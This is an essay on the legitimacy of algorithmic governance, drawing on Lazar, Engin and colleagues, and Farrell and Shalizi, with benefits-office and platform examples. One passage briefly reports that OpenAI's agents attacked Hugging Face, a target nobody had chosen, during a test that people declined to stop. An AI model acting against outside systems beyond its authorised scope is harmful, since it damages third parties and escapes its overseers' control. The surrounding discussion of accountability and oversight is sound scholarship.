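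An algorithm that governs gives power to the people who run it. A marketplace, for example, can ruin a seller by moving her down the search results. It also affects how much power users have over one another, for instance by making it easy for a crowd to harass one person. Over years it can change whole institutions, as it has changed advertising and the news.

Much of this power works differently from law. A law forbids something and threatens a penalty, but people can still do it, whereas an intermediary can remove the option. Meta, for example, could have banned users of its virtual world Horizon from groping each other's avatars, but instead it introduced a boundary that prevents avatars from getting that close. Lazar calls this pre-emptive governance, which also includes creating new options and steering people towards some of them.

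The benefits office might govern like this without noticing. If a clerk at a counter asks for a bank statement, a claimant can explain why she can't safely get one, and the clerk may accept a letter from her employer instead. If an online form won't go through until she uploads a statement, she has nobody to persuade. She gets no refusal to appeal, and the office has no record of her.

Lazar thinks the combination of reach and flexibility is new. Laws and languages shape the lives of millions but change slowly, and no single person controls them. A matchmaker or a broker can adapt to each client but can serve only a limited number. One executive can order a software change that alters how a platform treats billions of people, and the software can still adapt to each of them. This is alarming, but it also means that an identifiable person could fix a problem, which is rarely true of customs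 or markets.

Lazar tests theories of authority with an imaginary online world called Pre-Emptopolis, where people spend most of their lives and the software makes every breach of the rules impossible. Nobody there issues commands or punishes anyone, and nobody obeys, because disobedience isn't an option. The inhabitants could still ask what gave the designers the right to choose the rules, a question that wouldn't arise if authority were only the right to command and punish. He concludes that governing itself needs justifying, and defines it as settling, applying and, if necessary, enforcing the norms of an institution or community.

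### Purpose, procedure and authority

Lazar asks three questions about governing power: what it is for, how it is used, and who holds it. If a ruler has good aims but no limits, the people under him aren't secure, because he could change his mind tomorrow. Even with strict limits, he may still have no right to rule. Lazar uses "legitimacy" only for the second, procedural question, but here an arrangement is legitimate only if it has a satisfactory answer to all three.

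Lazar illustrates the difference with the Oversight Board, which Facebook created to review some of its moderation decisions. He finds the board's decisions often reasonable and its procedures impeccable. But its power comes from the company's choice to set it up, and users never authorised it. In his view, authority to govern has to come from the community it affects, through democratic procedures.

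On procedure, he lists five limits that the governed should be able to impose:

- **Authorship:** they can influence the rules.
- **Transparency:** they can find out what the rules are and how officials apply them.
- **Consistency:** the rules apply in the same way to everyone.
- **Accountability:** they can hold the people who apply the rules responsible for misconduct.
- **Resistibility:** they can refuse to comply, openly and together with others, when everything else fails.

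Law meets some of the requirements of legitimacy as a by-product. A government that relies on people to follow its laws has to publish them, and people can always break a law in protest. Software can control behaviour without being public or leaving room for protest, so somebody has to deliberately make it public and build in that room. The explanation field on the German tax return, which an official has to read, is a modest example of such room. The benefits office could likewise let people submit a claim without a required document and explain why.

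Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that the powerful owe explanations to the whole political community as well as to the person affected. Under his publicity requirement, reasonably competent members of the community must be able to determine whether those who govern them do so legitimately and with proper authority.

This standard is easier to meet than the one in Danaher's first premise, because a good explanation depends on what its audience needs. The woman whose former husband slept on her sofa needs to know which facts counted against her. A citizen checking the office needs to know who authorised the agents, how often they are wrong and for whom, and what happens after an error. The citizen can understand all of that without tracing any decision through the model.

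Lazar describes three sources of opacity, which call for different responses. Some systems are secret, and a law can require their owners to disclose them. Others have too many parts for one person to follow, so the office needs a team that can. Disclosure doesn't help much with the hardest case, learning systems whose inner workings nobody understands, but the office can still publish what such a system does in thousands of test cases. Most citizens would have to trust the testers, which Danaher would see as rule by experts again, but rival experts could repeat the tests.

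Lazar describes how Anthropic trained its Claude language models with an early set of written principles, some from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and others from Apple's terms of service. One copy of the model produced pairs of answers, another copy chose the answer in each pair that better fitted the principles, and training then favoured such answers. The principles overlapped and conflicted, and Anthropic largely left the model to interpret them. Lazar therefore thinks that the model, as well as the company, governs users to some extent. Societies let judges and officials interpret vague standards because they can hold those people to account, but they can't hold a model to account.

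### Four requirements and a non-delegable core

Engin and colleagues build their whole account around that difference. They set four requirements for legitimate authority, and think that when one fails the others tend to fail with it:

- **Accountability:** a person or institution bears responsibility, and others can punish, remove or overrule them.
- **Traceable authority:** every decision has an unbroken authorisation chain behind it.
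- **Consent:** the authority comes from those subject to it, who can understand and shape the arrangement in practice.
- **Revisability:** people can contest decisions, and their challenge reaches a person who can correct the error.

Engin and colleagues distinguish accountability from answerability. An agent is answerable if auditors can read its logs and test its decisions. Accountability requires someone who can lose something, such as a job or an election.

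A complete chain of authorisation can still lead to the wrong level of government. Scotland and Wales run their own health services, but the UK Parliament controls data protection law and the regulation of medical devices. When a Scottish hospital uses an AI system, the authorisation may therefore come from a parliament that isn't responsible for the hospital. A government with several levels has to check that each system's authorisation traces back to the level that voters hold responsible for the service.

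A sound chain isn't enough for the "non-delegable core", the decisions that involve fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences, or moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance. For these, Engin and colleagues require a person to be present in the act of deciding, rather than supervising from a distance or reading the results afterwards. They argue that software can't bear responsibility at any level of ability, and they leave open how good it may become, whereas Weizenbaum claimed that computers lack the wisdom to decide well. Greater ability makes the problem worse, because people find it harder to question a system that is nearly always right.

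The four criteria are very broad if each is sufficient alone. A speeding fine is an exercise of coercive power, but few people would insist that an official decide each one. Engin and colleagues leave the exact boundary in each field to later work. Their note on fundamental rights suggests a sensible way to draw it, since they have in mind rights whose violation nobody can adequately remedy afterwards. That would separate a fine, which is refunded if the driver wins an appeal, from the loss of a home, which a family may not get back.

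On this reading, an office can move some decisions out of the core by making them reversible. If payments continue until a claimant has had an appeal, software could refuse a claim over a missing payslip, because the refusal would do little lasting harm. The case of the former husband stays in the core even if payments continue, because somebody has to judge what counts as living together as a couple.

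### Where the authorisation chain ends

An office might try to satisfy these requirements by having one AI system supervise another. Engin and colleagues argue that this lengthens the authorisation chain without ending it in a person. This holds however reliable the supervising system is, because it has nothing to lose if it misses an error.

A defender of automation can reply that the chain of responsibility already ends with a person. The head of the office sets the objective, can stop the agents and answers for the results, much as a minister answers for the acts of officials. In the *Carltona* case of 1943, an English court held that an official's decision counts as the minister's own, partly because no minister could personally make every decision in a department. Australian social security law applies the same idea to software by treating a decision made by a computer program under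 the secretary's control as the secretary's decision.

Two of Engin and colleagues' arguments bear on the comparison with ministers, though they don't discuss it directly. They argue, as Hart did in his account of open texture, that people who write a framework don't thereby decide the cases they didn't foresee. They also insist that people be present in the act of deciding, and a minister who supervises a department isn't present when it refuses a claim.

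If the second argument rules out the minister, it also rules out ordinary government, because human officials already decide most cases in the minister's absence. But two people are accountable when an official refuses a claim. The minister answers to parliament, and the official can explain what happened and face discipline. If an agent replaces the official, the minister is still accountable, but no person made the individual decision.

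The defender is right that a chain can still lead up to a minister and an electorate, however many supervising algorithms it contains. Engin and colleagues have a better case at the lower end of the chain, where the claimant meets the state, though their wording doesn't distinguish between the two ends.

How much the missing official matters depends on which questions need answering. If the office makes 40 wrongful refusals a day, as in the earlier example, it makes 10,000 in a year of 250 working days. A minister who discussed ten of these cases in parliament every year would cover one in a thousand. Ministers can realistically answer for the error rate, the objective and the choice of software, but they can't tell each of 10,000 people why the office didn't believe them.

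The law sometimes holds people responsible for harm they didn't directly cause. An employer, for example, usually has to pay when one of its drivers injures somebody while working. The head of a benefits office could answer for overpayments and late payments on the same basis, because money can repair that kind of harm. This approach works poorly for taking a child from its parents, because the family needs someone who weighed the evidence and can defend the conclusion. The defender's reply therefore works best for decisions outside the core, and the two sides disagree less than their principles suggest.

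Even outside the core, naming a person at the top in a statute is not enough. Australia had ministers, a departmental secretary and its rule about computer decisions throughout Robodebt, but Engin and colleagues point out that it still took a royal commission to establish who was accountable. An office should therefore record in advance who is responsible for the objective, for the software and for stopping it, and what happens to each person who fails.

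Having a person at the other end can become a formality too, if caseworkers accept whatever the agent recommends. Engin and colleagues recognise this danger, but their principle doesn't remove it. An office that accepts the principle should budget for the about 110 reviewers that proper checks would need.

### Whether software is easier to hold to account

Engin and colleagues think the strongest objection is instead that software can be more consistent than a bureaucracy and easier to inspect and challenge. An auditor can run the same claim through an agent a thousand times, changing one fact each time, which would be impractical with a caseworker. Coglianese and Lehr defend automation partly because of advantages like these.

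They concede the advantages but reply that these improve what a system does without settling who answers for it. The distinction is fair, but they don't say how much accuracy a government should give up to keep a person accountable. If caseworkers wrongly refuse 40 people a day and the software alone would refuse 10, leaving the decisions to caseworkers harms 30 more people a day. The core is also supposed to hold "regardless of technical capability", which is in tension with their own warning about governments that decline to use capable systems.

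The office can avoid most of this conflict by refusing a claim only when the software and a caseworker both favour refusal. There would then be no more than the software's 10 wrongful refusals, and fewer if caseworkers caught any of them. A person would also have decided every refusal. But the office would pay some claims it should have refused, and it would still need the caseworkers. This rule works for benefits because a wrong approval usually does less harm than a wrong refusal. It would be harder to use in child protection, where leaving a child with violent parents can be as disastrous as taking one from good parents.

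### Patterns that no single decision reveals

Engin and colleagues extend the core to harm that builds up over many small decisions. Suppose the benefits office decides 5,000 claims a day from people with foreign qualifications and 5,000 from otherwise similar people without them. It refuses 11% of the first group and 10% of the second. Each refusal may look defensible on its own, but the first group receives 50 more refusals a day.

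The random variation in a gap between two groups of *n* claims each, with an average refusal rate *p*, is about

√(2 × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*).

For one day this is about 0.6 percentage points, so a gap of one point could easily be chance. After five days it is about 0.27 points, and chance is very unlikely to explain the same gap. Someone who follows the totals could therefore find within a week a gap that a caseworker reading individual files might never find. The gap alone doesn't prove unfairness, since the groups may differ in other ways, but it is a good reason to investigate.

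Their main examples come from online media, including content moderation, ranking and the labelling of AI-generated images. Suppose a feed shows each of 10 million users 200 posts a day, and an update reduces the share of local news from 2% to 1.5%. Nobody would appeal against seeing one fewer local story a day, but local newspapers would lose 10 million views a day. If enough readers never hear about a council's decisions, the effect on local democracy could be serious, even though each individual ranking was trivial.

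Engin and colleagues require an institution to monitor the whole population continuously and to have the power to correct what it finds. They don't ask for a person to be present for each of these rankings, which would be impossible. Software can do the counting while people judge whether a pattern is acceptable. For these patterns, Engin and colleagues accept something close to the minister's role, provided the person in that role sees the right figures and can act on them.

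Some patterns build up over time and limit what later governments can do. If an office closes its counters, lets its caseworkers go and depends on one supplier, the next government may need years to replace the system, and the voters who inherit it never had a say. Engin and colleagues count this as a failure of legitimacy even if the system works well today.

### Whether a bureaucracy could do without people

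Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi doubt that algorithms could ever govern entirely by themselves. *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) describes AI, like markets and bureaucracies, as a systematic way of reorganising relations among people. A language model connects its users with the people who wrote the texts it was trained on, although the users seem to be dealing only with a machine. Farrell and Shalizi think it is a mistake to treat such models as early versions of self-motivated agents. They don't expect even artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities, to bring a "truly post-human bureaucracy".

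In the benefits office, an agent's refusal would still depend on many people. Officials made the past decisions that it learned from, the supplier's staff wrote its instructions, and claimants' advisers find out which phrases get a claim approved. Without caseworkers, a claimant would have much more trouble finding these people. The authorisation chain would still be just as necessary, but it would be harder to trace.

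This helps correct the idea that machines simply take over, but the presence of people somewhere in a system doesn't make them responsible for it. Someone who wrote a web page that a model learned from isn't responsible for the decisions a benefits office makes with that model. Denying that models have motives also settles little in practice. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face although nobody at OpenAI had chosen that target, and Hugging Face had to deal with the attack whether or not the agents had motives. Still, blaming only the agents would overlook the people who designed the test and decided in June not to stop it.

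### States and private platforms

The four requirements apply to anyone who governs, but a public office and a company start from very different positions.

| Requirement | Benefits office in a democracy | Video platform |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Parliament can remove the minister | The board can remove the chief executive |
| Traceable authority | Leads to the electorate, if each link is clear | Leads to the shareholders |
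| Consent | Citizens vote for those who make the rules | Users accept a contract, often without a good alternative |
| Revisability | Claimants can appeal, and courts can bind the office | Users can complain, and outside bodies often can't bind the company |

Engin and colleagues describe the state's shortcomings as contingent and the platform's as structural. A ministry that doesn't understand its software could hire people who do, but a company's managers still answer to its owners even if it becomes more careful and more open. Lazar reasons the same way about the Oversight Board.

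For people who can't vote, the state's advantage is smaller than this suggests. The EU's travel permit scheme will use software to check visitors who can't take part in European elections. The United Arab Emirates plans to use agents across half its government operations, but its voters choose only half the members of an advisory council, and most residents are foreigners. There, too, the chain ends with rulers whom the people they govern can't remove. Engin and colleagues are right that states *can* have the full set of democratic institutions, but a particular state still has to show that it does.

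Platforms have weaker powers over any one person. YouTube can't imprison anyone or take away a home, so most of its individual decisions probably fall outside the core, although closing an account that someone relies on for their living may come close. Its influence over what a whole society watches belongs to the aggregate part of the core, where Engin and colleagues want a public monitor.

Lazar doesn't conclude that platforms should stop governing. Users want the services and need protection from each other, and a state that passes a law against online harassment will often need the platform to apply it. But a legislature can authorise the main rules and give a public body the power to watch for patterns. The EU's Digital Services Act partly does this. The largest platforms must assess every year how their systems might harm elections and public debate, and must pay for an independent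 audit. They face fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover if they break the law. However, they still write most of the rules that moderators and software enforce.

Letting users decide is hard in practice. In 2009 Facebook promised that votes on its terms of service would be binding if 30% of active users took part. About 670,000 people voted in December 2012, and nearly nine in ten opposed the company's proposals, but the threshold was around 300 million voters. Facebook went ahead with the changes, one of which abolished the votes.
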